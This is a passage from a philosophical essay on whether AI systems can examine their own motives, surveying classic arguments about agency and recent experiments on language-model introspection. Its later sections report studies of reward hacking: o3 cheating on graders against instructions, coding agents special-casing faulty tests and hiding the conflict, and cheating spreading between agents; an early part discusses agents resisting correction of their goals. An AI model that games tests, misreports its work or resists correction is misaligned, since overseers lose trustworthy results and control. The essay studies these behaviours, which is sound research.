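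Hibbard argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that the agent is safe from harmful changes even if it chooses arbitrarily between equally good options. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to compute faster.

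The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must start by choosing optimally and must know what each change to itself would do. Neither its scores nor its beliefs about the world may depend on those changes. The result also covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the information that its goal responds to. A delivery machine that kept its goal unchanged might still make its own counter record false deliveries.

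These conditions also don't require the goal to be good. The theorem holds whether the goal is to deliver parcels, prevent deliveries or count lamp posts. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the original goal wrongly and later want to correct it, the agent will resist. Protecting its goal may therefore show that a machine can represent and compare its own motives, but it is not evidence that the machine has judged any of them.

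### What the second level has to do

Suppose the delivery machine learns that its night runs keep people awake. This affects its decisions only if tired customers order fewer parcels. Its review of its goals would matter only if the lost sleep could count against the parcel goal itself, and if the machine then delivered less at night even though this scores badly by that goal.

A second-order verdict on a motive needs grounds, and adding a third level would only raise the question of where that level's grounds come from. Watson's idea of a standpoint is more helpful. A person can judge one of her ends by others that she accepts for the moment, and later judge those in turn, so no end has to be the highest.

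Giving the machine two goals with a fixed rate of exchange would not be enough. If an hour of quiet counted as much as two parcels, the noisy week in the forecast would score 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 and the quiet one 40 + 2 × 60 = 160. The machine would choose the quiet week, but it would protect the exchange rate just as the original machine protected its single goal. It must also be able to revise the rate in response to reasons, such as how badly people need the parcels and the sleep.

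People may have a fixed formula too, only a more complicated one, but that would tell us little about whether their motives are their own. Everitt and colleagues note that, for an agent that cannot modify itself, any way of choosing maximises some utility function, namely the one that gives the highest value to whatever the agent chooses. That would be true both of the hunter who gives up killing rabbits for sport and of someone who never questions anything.

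The test is how the change came about. If the hunter stopped because she came to think that the rabbits suffer, and would have carried on if she had found that they don't, then a consideration that did not come from her love of hunting has changed what she does. By this test, a machine could also reassess its motives, whatever we decide about its desires. But the hunter's reassessment did not need a second level, since she may have been thinking only about rabbits and not about her own desires.

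A second level helps when a motive is distorting the judgement. Watson describes desires that affect what people think is worth doing while the desires last, so that when people are calm they see a need to guard against them. The hunter may notice that she finds hunting easiest to justify when she is angry, which she would not learn by thinking harder about rabbits. Similarly, if a coding agent found that it mostly calls tests faulty after failing them, it would have a reason to distrust that verdict that it could not get from reading the test.

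## Whether anything can act without reflecting

The hunter could give up hunting without thinking about her own motives, and a fox never thinks about its motives at all. On most accounts of first-order agency, both act. Four well-known arguments cast doubt on whether the fox does. Each is meant to show that only a being that can think about its own acting or thinking could have something that seems essential to action: a reason, a belief, an intention or an author. If one of them succeeds, the fox does not hunt in the full sense, and a machine acts only if it can reflect.

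### Answering "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", asking for the agent's reason, applies to it. A man asked why he is working a pump can say that he is filling the water tank. If someone asks why he is casting a shadow on the rocks, he may say that he didn't know he was, and then the question does not apply. Unlike an onlooker, he doesn't have to watch his arm to know that he is pumping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and the early Davidson both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which can be expressed as a short piece of reasoning, such as "the tank needs filling, and pumping will fill it."

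One could turn this into an argument that action requires reflection:

1. Something acts only if it does something intentionally.
2. It does something intentionally only if it can say, from its own standpoint, why it is doing it.
3. It can say why only if it can take its own acting as an object.
4. So only something that can take its own acting as an object can act.

Anscombe herself would not have accepted the second premise. She pointed out that we also ask why a cat is crouching and slinking along, and we answer that it is stalking a bird. So the question applies to the cat even though the cat cannot answer it.

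The third premise also establishes less than it seems to. When the man says he is filling the tank, he shows that he knows what he is doing, which is a kind of self-monitoring. But he is talking about the tank, not about his desire to fill it, and he need not have judged whether that desire should move him. So even if the argument worked, it would not show that action requires self-evaluation or self-government.

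The coding agent that rewrote the test file can easily produce an answer to "Why?". But an onlooker who had read the transcript could give the same answer, and the man at the pump does not learn what he is doing from a record of his actions. Finding out how a model arrives at such answers requires experiments.

An answer can also give more than one kind of reason. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) distinguishes the reasons why someone behaves as she does from the reasons for which she acts. If someone misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but is not a reason for which he stayed away. If he sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting for that reason. A robot's programming and surroundings explain its behaviour in the first way. Sandis asks whether robots can also act on considerations that they take to favour what they do. The fact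 that training rewarded the coding agent for passing tests is a reason why it edited the file. If the agent had a reason for which it edited the file, that reason would be that the user wants the tests to pass.

An agent may be able to take a consideration to favour an action without reflecting on it. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that an animal can have reasons of its own without having concepts of them. What the animal perceives does not trigger a fixed response, and explains its behaviour only in combination with its intentions. If one means to an end fails, the animal can try another. A fox that finds the henhouse door shut and digs under the fence fits this description without considering its reasons as reasons. The coding agent also tried other means after its first repairs failed, so on Hurley's view its inability to reflect would not be enough to show that it had no reasons.

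### Whether believing takes the concept of belief

Donald Davidson's argument in "Rational Animals" (1982) concerns belief, which his theory of action treats as one of the causes of every action. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs the argument about belief. With a premise about action added, it runs as follows:

1. Whatever acts has beliefs.
2. Whatever has beliefs has the concept of belief.
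3. Whatever has the concept of belief has language.
4. So whatever acts has language.

Davidson uses the example of surprise to support the second premise, the one that requires thought about thought. Suppose a woman believes her keys are in her bag, looks, and doesn't find them. Davidson thinks she can be surprised only if she recognises that her belief was false, which requires a belief about a belief. The lecture notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point with male wasps that try to mate with an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp. A man who made a comparable mistake could discover it later, but the wasp can't, and on Davidson's view it has no belief that could be mistaken.

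To support the third premise, Davidson argues that a creature gets the idea of a mistake only by communicating with others. In the notes' example, two monkeys scream when they see a lion. One of them then responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle because the light is poor, which gives the other an example of a wrong response. Davidson calls this triangulation, because each monkey responds both to the lion and to the other monkey's response.

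Roskies thinks the argument seems convincing only because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between premises. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that others can have false beliefs. Many psychologists think children first understand this at about four. But a two-year-old can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that she has beliefs, so the second premise is false. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third premise is false instead.

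In a much weaker sense, having the concept only means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Surprise would be good evidence of that, and it doesn't require language. In an experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), infants as young as five months saw one toy and then another disappear behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Other primates also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

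Roskies also considers an intermediate sense, the ability to attribute to oneself and others states that represent the world. Low-ranking primates in one experiment approached food only when a dominant male could not see it, which suggests that they can track what others see. Roskies admits that there is weaker evidence that any animal attributes beliefs.

Davidson could answer that a long look is not surprise in his sense. Training a language model also involves measuring mismatches between its predictions and the words that actually came next, and we would not conclude from this that the model has the concept of belief. This is a fair objection to relying on looking times, because something can register a mismatch without recognising a mistake. But if surprise takes more than infants show, Davidson needs another reason to think that having beliefs requires being capable of surprise. An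 infant who looks for a toy in one place and then in another seems to have beliefs about where it is, whether or not she is capable of surprise in his sense.

Davidson did not apply the argument to machines, and "Rational Animals" leaves open whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came about. A language model appears to have language, but Davidson also requires a speaker to share a world with others. A plain chatbot shares little with its users except text, but a coding agent and its user can run the same test. If they disagree about whether the program works, the result can show which of them was wrong. This resembles the monkeys' situation on a small scale. So the argument that most firmly excludes foxes may be a weaker reason to exclude coding agents.

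### The first-person perspective

Lynne Rudder Baker's "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981) is directly about machines. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, states the argument in a slightly stronger form, which amounts to this:

1. Only something that can form intentions can be an agent.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
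4. So machines cannot be agents.

In her third premise, Baker claimed only that machines lack a first-person perspective. Berkich adds "necessarily" because Baker concludes that computers can't act, not just that none has acted yet.

The first-person perspective is irreducible because no name or description can replace "I". Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. A coding agent might read in a log that process 4127 is filling the disk and conclude that process 4127 should stop, without registering that it is process 4127. Baker adopts Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to form an intention is to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought. She argues that this requires being able to think of one's thoughts as one's own, which she calls second-order consciousness. In her view, machines can't do this because they only apply rules to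 separate pieces of input, and no amount of third-person information about oneself compels one to conclude "that is me".

Berkich rejects the second premise. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger, he would lose precious seconds. On Davidson's theory, Thog acts if his desire to escape and his belief that climbing will save him cause the climb in the right way. Berkich accepts that the belief must be about Thog himself, but denies that Thog must think of himself as "I".

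This seems right about Thog, but a belief that happens to be about oneself is not enough. Oedipus has beliefs about Laius's killer, who is Oedipus himself, and they don't lead him to give himself up. The coding agent's belief about process 4127 would not make it stop writing to the disk either. An agent needs information connected to its control of its own actions.

Baker later distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals have. A dog that wants a bone and remembers where she buried it can go there and dig without identifying herself as the one who wants it, because her wants and perceptions already guide her movements. Baker calls such creatures minimal agents and reserves the robust perspective for rational and moral agents. So her final position no longer supports the claim that nothing can act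 without reflecting. Berkich thinks extending the rudimentary perspective to artefacts could allow for minimal machine agency.

Berkich also argues that Baker's idea of a program is too narrow. It fits a toy car whose route depends on notches cut into a plastic disc. But machines can gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, and write their own programs. Mission control gave the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* their destinations, but the rovers mapped the terrain and chose their own routes. Berkich regards this as the crudest sort of intention.

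This second reply does not answer Baker's argument for the third premise, because a rover's map is third-person information wherever it comes from. A better reply is that nothing compels children to take the step to "that is me" either, yet they take it as they grow up. Berkich points out that Baker never explains how they do this. Without an explanation, we cannot tell whether machines lack what makes the step possible.

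### Being the author of a movement

Christine Korsgaard's argument starts from the difference between something an agent does and something that her fear or hunger does through her. It has five steps:

1. A movement is an action only if the agent as a whole is its author.
2. If an incentive such as fear directly caused the movement, the agent would be its puppet and not its author.
3. So an action requires a principle of the agent's own, which determines how she responds to the incentive.
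4. A being that is aware of its incentives can ask whether to act on them, so a principle is its own only if it endorses the principle.
5. So such a being acts only by endorsing the principle of its movement.

The fourth step rests on Korsgaard's view of human beings. Korsgaard (2022, *Precis of Fellow Creatures*) describes us as aware of the considerations that move us, able to evaluate them, and able to change our conduct accordingly. Korsgaard (2009, *The Activity of Reason*) suggests that a reason is a ground for belief or action that the person has endorsed. On this view, reasons are not simply there for us to find, and we cannot decide what to do without them.

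The conclusion applies only to beings that are aware of their incentives in this way. Kohler (2021) explains that, for Korsgaard, an animal's principles are its instincts. Unlike a frightened person, a frightened rabbit can't decide against hiding, fighting or running, but it still acts when it runs. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) denies that non-rational animals have normative self-government, the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. So Korsgaard, too, allows that an animal can act without reflecting.

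Korsgaard's account also has difficulty with unreflective human action. Suppose a woman eats the last biscuit while absorbed in a book. The action is surely hers, though she has endorsed no principle for it. Korsgaard could say that it is hers because she could have stopped to ask whether to eat the biscuit. But then the woman can be the author of an action without endorsing anything. Korsgaard accepts that agency comes in degrees, but according to *Agency's Constitutive Normativity*, this is hard to reconcile with her view of authorship.

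Korsgaard's view that animals can act without reflecting could also apply to machines. If instinct can provide a rabbit's principles, a disposition formed by training might provide a coding agent's. One could still deny that the coding agent is an agent, but the reason would have to be something other than its lack of reflection. Korsgaard holds that a creature's good is to function well, and that this is essentially the same thing as its life. The coding agent has no life to maintain, so its disposition would not serve its own good as the rabbit's instinct does.

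### Agents without thoughts

In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) starts from examples he thinks we already recognise as action, such as swimming, eating and mating. He takes them to be functional, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and not just from a subsystem. On this view, a paramecium, a single-celled organism, acts when it swims, even though it has no beliefs or intentions, while a deer that freezes in the headlights behaves but does not act.

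It isn't clear what the central capacities of a single cell are, or why the deer's freezing does not come from the deer's central capacities. Burge offers the description as a guide, not a definition, so it cannot settle disputed cases like the coding agent. Fulda instead describes the agency of bacteria as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action in their surroundings. In Fulda's view, bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines, but they cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinkers can.

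We may still doubt that a paramecium acts, but it is much harder to doubt that a baby acts when she reaches for a toy. To deny it, we would have to be more confident in a premise about reasons, beliefs, intentions or authorship than we are that the baby is doing something, and none of the four arguments has a premise that certain.

Putting reflection first also faces a more general problem, because examining one's motives is itself an action. If every action required an act of reflection, that act would require another, and nobody could begin. A defender must therefore say that agents need only the ability to reflect. But then a child could not act until she had this ability. More plausibly, she learns to examine her actions after years of acting. Roskies makes a similar point about belief, since having beliefs about one's beliefs seems to depend on being able to have beliefs.

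### Talk of reasons without a life to lead

Tomczyk contrasts this reflective conception of agency with an enactive one. Enactivists understand thinking and perceiving as activities of a body in its surroundings. Barandiaran and his co-authors draw their conditions for agency from this tradition, and these require self-maintenance, not reflection. Hurricanes and candle flames also maintain themselves for a while, but not by norms of their own. Tomczyk expects that an artificial system that met the conditions would function just like a living organism without being biologically alive.

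The enactive and reflective conceptions rank bacteria and language-model agents in opposite orders. A bacterium is an agent on the enactive conception but far from being one on the reflective conception. A language-model agent does not maintain itself, but it can discuss its reasons at length. Tomczyk (2025) argues in *Podmiotowość refleksyjna a autonomia sensomotoryczna w kontekście sprawczości sztucznych systemów poznawczych* that the enactive conception is more useful for debates about the moral implications of AI, though she admits that it cannot do everything the standard definition does.

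Children act before they can talk about their reasons. A baby reaches for things in her first year, talks about what she wants at two or three, and only later learns to defend what she did. So anyone who can explain why she took a toy can already want toys, look for them, and take them. This makes the ability to give reasons a reliable sign of first-order agency in people, which may be partly why philosophers have found it natural to define agency by that ability.

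Language models have reversed this order. They learned from text to explain actions before engineers connected them to tools that let them do anything else, and whether they have goals of their own is still in dispute. So we cannot tell from a model's fluent answer to "Why did you edit the test file?" whether it has the simpler capacities that a child would need to give such an answer. We have to look for those capacities separately, for example with the causal test of Kenton and his colleagues.

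For the same reason, someone who holds the reflective conception cannot avoid the dispute about first-order agency by citing a model's self-criticism. If the model has no motives, a paragraph criticising them is not about anything, however sensible it sounds.

### The shmagent

Suppose someone nevertheless insists on a demanding definition of agency, and a machine meets every part of it except reflection. David Enoch calls such a being a shmagent, something very similar to an agent that lacks a feature some philosopher has built into the definition. He introduced shmagents to argue against constitutivism, the view that norms such as moral requirements follow from what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard's theory is constitutivist because she thinks that anyone who acts is thereby committed to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality.

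*New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) explains the objection with chess. Someone who ignores the rules of chess is playing another game, called shmess. The rules of chess give her no reason to play chess instead of shmess. In the same way, if certain norms come with being an agent, we can still ask why anyone should be an agent and not a shmagent. If we can avoid the feature of agency that is supposed to explain the norms, the explanation fails.

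Constitutivists usually reply that nobody can step outside agency the way one can stop playing chess. Asking whether to be an agent is already an action, and so is trying to stop being one. Evan Tiffany objects that the agency we can't escape in this way may be too minimal to support strong norms. Leffler thinks this objection assumes without argument that more than one kind of agency is relevant. Korsgaard's rabbit shows that there is at least one other kind, but a constitutivist can still say that animal agency is too different to matter for the norms.

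Suppose the coding agent pursues goals, learns what its commands do and changes its plans when they fail, but never endorses a principle. On Korsgaard's account of human action it would be a shmagent, and we might say that it didn't really edit the test file. But whether or not the machine has endorsed anything, the file would be just as wrong, and the user could still explain the change by the goal it served, expect the machine to look for another way to pass the tests if the file were read-only, and take precautions.

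The definition would limit what we could say to the machine. We could not tell it that, simply by acting, it had committed itself to a principle that forbids faking results. Constitutivists usually answer the question "Why should I be an agent?" by saying that asking it is already an action. If the machine wrote that question, they could give this answer only after showing that the machine was asking something and not merely producing a sentence.

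Whether the machine could be to blame would remain open. Someone might excuse it because, by her definition of action, it only did something like editing the file. But that definition does not explain why blame requires endorsing a principle, so she would have to give some other reason to excuse a machine that had a goal, knew what its command would do and could have done something else.

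## What present AI systems show of the second level

Experiments can partly answer whether the coding agent can examine its own motives, and researchers have run many since 2025. Two proposals from around the start of that work describe what to look for.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intentional agency, which works through beliefs, desires and intentions, from reflective and rational agency. A reflective agent also has attitudes about its beliefs, desires and intentions, so it can accept or reject them. A rational agent can also ask whether its attitudes are justified, and can adopt principles as rules of conduct. Second-order agency covers both reflective and rational agency.

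Each kind of agency might make a system a moral patient, a being to which others can have duties. On one theory of welfare, getting what you want makes your life go better even if you feel nothing when you get it, so an intentional agent could already have interests, and we could owe something even to a wanton. Reflective agents can also have preferences about how they relate to others, and rational agents can make agreements. Long and colleagues concluded that engineers could already build some of the key properties of these agents, but they did not conclude that the language-model agents of 2024 were agents in any of these senses.

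One of these properties is called metacognition. An example is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play Minecraft. It sets itself goals and reviews its past attempts. But reviewing why a plan failed can help it get better at reaching a goal. Like the thermostat that learns to cut off earlier, Voyager could do this without evaluating whether the goal was worth pursuing.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, holds that an entity needs agency, theory of mind and self-awareness to be a person. Ward divides self-awareness into knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection. For example, a system might know that programs of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't realise it is one. Self-reflection, the ability to evaluate oneself and change as a result, comes closest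 to second-order agency. Ward found the evidence on present systems "surprisingly inconclusive" and knew of no test of self-reflection.

Newer results have strengthened the case for agency. Ward asks that an agent adapt robustly in many environments, and models now do far better in games whose rules they must discover. Results on theory of mind are still mixed, since accuracy falls when each layer of belief depends on a separate event. Most of the new work is on introspection, which is a form of self-monitoring.

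### Noticing a planted thought

A language model computes its output in layers, and the numbers that pass through them are its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models noticed concepts planted in their activations. To find the activation pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations after the words "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

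Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to report noticing something before writing the concept's name, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text, as an onlooker could. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

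Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to agency. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted "bread" in the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to use its earlier activity to decide whether it intended an output. However, a simple comparison between the word and the earlier activity would give the same result without the model representing an intention as an intention.

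Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its own state must be accurate. It must depend causally on that state, and the influence must run inside the model rather than through its earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. A model with the concept "love" planted in it might begin "I am thinking about" and then output "love", which would be accurate even though the model had not first recognized the thought as its own. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that Claude meets the last criterion.

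Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers. But it named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer, and when it named a specific wrong one, it said "apple" three times out of four. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They compare this with a well-known account of human introspection in which people notice that something is going on in them and then make up an explanation. The models' answers also need careful controls, because at one setting where detection was high, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

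Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect interference with their activations. They added trials that changed only the text, by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models that had passed Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two cases apart. A general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain this. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and be right nearly every time without monitoring its states as such.

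Others think that noticing an internal irregularity is a kind of introspection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller models to identify the position or answer "none". On average, the models identified the right position between 44 and 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Random disturbances of the same size did not produce this result. The researchers traced the reports to two small groups of components, one that affects whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position. When they redirected the second group to a different position, the models most often named that position instead.

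This makes it hard to deny that some models track something about their own states. Under the definition used here, detecting that something is unusual is enough for self-monitoring, so a thermostat that logs its errors also qualifies. Self-evaluation requires more. The hunter has to recognise that anger is making hunting seem justified, and she couldn't do that if she knew only that something in her was unusual and guessed "apple".

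### States that move a model and stay out of its reports

An agent may also have motives that influence it without anything alerting it to them. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains, the information that shapes its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses itself. We tend to assume that these are the same in people, but they can differ in language models.

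Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the open model OLMo 3 32B to identify the sentence. They also trained a simple classifier to do the same from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98 percent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99 percent of the time and the model 90 percent. The classifier did better than chance even on an untrained network. So the disturbance is easy to detect in the activations, and a model that learns to report it need not have any broader knowledge of its own workings.

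A state can also influence a model's behaviour while barely showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an induced "pain" state that changes what a model does and remains detectable in the activations where its answer forms. The model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, when asked, it reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in control conditions.

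In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a small Qwen model always gave the same answer when researchers asked whether anything had changed, but it was less confident in that answer when they had interfered with the model. Given one trial with interference and one without, picking the one with lower confidence would identify the trial with interference about 65 percent of the time.

If a coding agent's drive to pass tests is like the induced pain state, asking the agent about its motives will not reveal that drive, even if the agent answers honestly. People also have motives they cannot report, like the man who realises only later that he wanted to end his friendship. The agent could still learn about its drive as he did, from a record of its own behaviour, and that might be enough for self-evaluation.

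### Whether a model knows more than an onlooker

Philosophers say a person has privileged access to her own hunger because she can know she is hungry without observing her own behavior. Researchers can test a model for such access by comparing its reports with those of a different model given the same text.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model wrote a sentence and estimated its own temperature, and other models estimated it from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that models told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature across the whole range tested. They were no more accurate about themselves than an outside model was. They seem to have judged by the style of the sentence, which an outside model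 could also do.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a stricter test. It compares models' answers to questions about sentences, such as whether they are grammatical, with the probabilities the models themselves give those sentences. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's, but the paper found that they did not.

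The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed, because some results point the other way. It reports that Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Singh and colleagues accept that this can show privileged access, but note that the model might be simulating its own answer. A person can likewise find out which of two cakes she would choose by imagining the choice, without forming any view about her taste in cakes.

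### Asking a model what it values

A verdict on one's own motives is hardly settled if it changes whenever someone rewords the question. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) show how much wording can matter. They gave seven leading models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure patience, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Someone who takes 11 dollars today rather than 30 in a week is very impatient.

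When Ozer and Nti added a sentence about being under pressure, the models' measured impatience rose 2.8-fold in fresh conversations and 12.6-fold when the same sentence followed answers the model had already given. The follow-up likely had a larger effect because it suggests that the questioner expects different answers. Ozer and Nti conclude that they were measuring a response to conversational cues, not a stable trait.

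They also gave the models dilemmas in which a shortcut was available, such as marking a failing test as skipped. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when answering as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human-like impulses. The second figure may only show how the models think a stressed human would behave, just as a novelist can write a thief's thoughts without changing her own values. But the first figure could also reflect a role, that of the well-behaved assistant.

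None of these questions requires a model to judge its own values. That would take something like Jeffrey's preferences among preferences. A researcher could ask a model whether it would rather have a successor that cares more about passing tests or one that cares more about reporting failures. The answer should stay the same when the researcher changes the order of the options, who seems to be asking, or what the asker seems to want. It should also stay the same when the preferred successor would do worse at something else the model favours.

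Stable answers would still not be enough, because a company that trains its model to describe its values in a certain way may get the same description however the question is worded. We also need to know whether the professed values affect what the model does.

### Condemning a shortcut and taking it

OpenAI's model o3 disowned its plan to fetch the grader's answer when METR asked about it. The model cheated in 0.7 percent of METR's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. In a further test, METR told o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR knew of only one case of a human tester cheating in the same way, although testers could earn money for high scores.

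These results have several possible explanations. METR suggests that o3 may have treated some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its shortcut was what the user wanted. It condemned its plan only when someone asked about it, so the judgement may not have existed while o3 was planning.

Ozer and Nti examined what five models wrote while working on 20 small programming tasks. In each task, one of five tests contradicted the written specification. One specification said to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test passed only if the code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would count as accepted when all tests passed.

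Two Claude models never cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 percent of runs, although it had chosen no shortcuts in the dilemmas. A Qwen model cheated in 69 percent and a DeepSeek model in 65 percent. In their reasoning, these three models identified the conflict 95 percent of the time, but they clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time.

After the researchers added one sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. So the models may have read the original instructions as putting the tests first, in which case writing special code to pass the faulty test was a dubious reading of the task and not a lapse. This does not excuse their failure to report the conflict, which a user would want to know about on either reading. But one can recognise that a test contradicts a specification, which is a judgement about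 the task, without yet judging one's own wish to pass.

A model's actions can also contradict its reports without any temptation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small OpenAI model that moves around a grid. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. The report failed to guide the model's next move, but this was not weakness of will, because the model had nothing to gain by hitting the wall.

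Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement akrasia, and Agolli discusses the corresponding conflict in belief, where an agent believes something it judges to be unjustified. Suppose an agent correctly finds a security flaw, but a usually reliable reviewer mistakenly warns that its reasoning looks defective. If the agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion, its belief conflicts with its judgement, even though the belief is correct. Dropping every conclusion it criticised would make the agent more consistent, but in this case it would also make the agent wrong. Self-government therefore can't just mean obeying every negative judgement about oneself.

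Agolli also asks whether such conflicting states belong to a single agent. The same doubt applies to o3, which worked on a task under one prompt and judged whether a plan fitted the user's intention under another. Each answer may be what o3 tends to produce for that kind of prompt, and nothing in o3 may have opposed the plan during the task. For a real conflict, o3's condemnation of the plan would have to be active while it was choosing what to do.

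### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could see of one another's work. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents solved programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-5.6. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work.

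One explanation is that agents treat the label as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Agents working alone, with nothing to copy, also cheated much more often after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. The other explanation is that the record gives agents working code that gets past the faulty test. This would explain why 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Both effects probably contribute.

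After a teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when it was labelled "accepted". The same reason not to cheat had very different effects depending on what the group seemed to tolerate. The label should have mattered less if the agents had judged for themselves that cheating was wrong and that judgement had governed them.

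People also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, according to a long line of research that Vaid draws on. Nobody infers that these people lack second-order volitions, so conformity alone does not show that an agent cannot reflect. It does suggest that what these agents wrote about the rule was not why they followed it when they worked alone.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This record doesn't establish self-government, because the model may never have wanted to cheat and so had no desire to overrule. A strong first-order desire to follow instructions would produce the same record. The ranking of models may also depend on the setting. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than its OpenAI rival.

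### Unwilling addict, wanton or neither

A model that takes a shortcut it condemns resembles the unwilling addict in that it acts against its own stated judgment. The resemblance is closest in o3, which went on cheating when METR told it not to. But the unwilling addict also resists, and nothing in METR's report suggests that o3 did. METR found that it described its shortcuts quite openly and carried them out. The models that Ozer and Nti tested are even less like the addict, since they stopped as soon as someone clarified the instructions, whereas telling an addict that abstaining takes priority does not cure him.

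The wanton fits Vaid's agents better. Suppose an agent wants both to pass and to follow the rules, but has no view about which desire it should act on. If a label in a shared file could change which one it acted on, it would behave much as Vaid's agents did.

But even this comparison assumes a lasting agent with desires of its own, as an addict has a craving that follows him wherever he goes. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, so the effect had nearly disappeared. The tendency seems to have belonged to the conversation more than to the model. If so, we have to decide whether we are calling the model or the conversation a wanton, and a single conversation leaves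 little time to form a view about one's own will.

If these systems have desires, present evidence makes them look more like wantons than unwilling addicts. But it does not rule out second-order volitions, because the experiments gave the models little opportunity to show any. The models could not lock the test file in advance or ask for help against their own tendency to cheat.

### Learned self-criticism and better evidence

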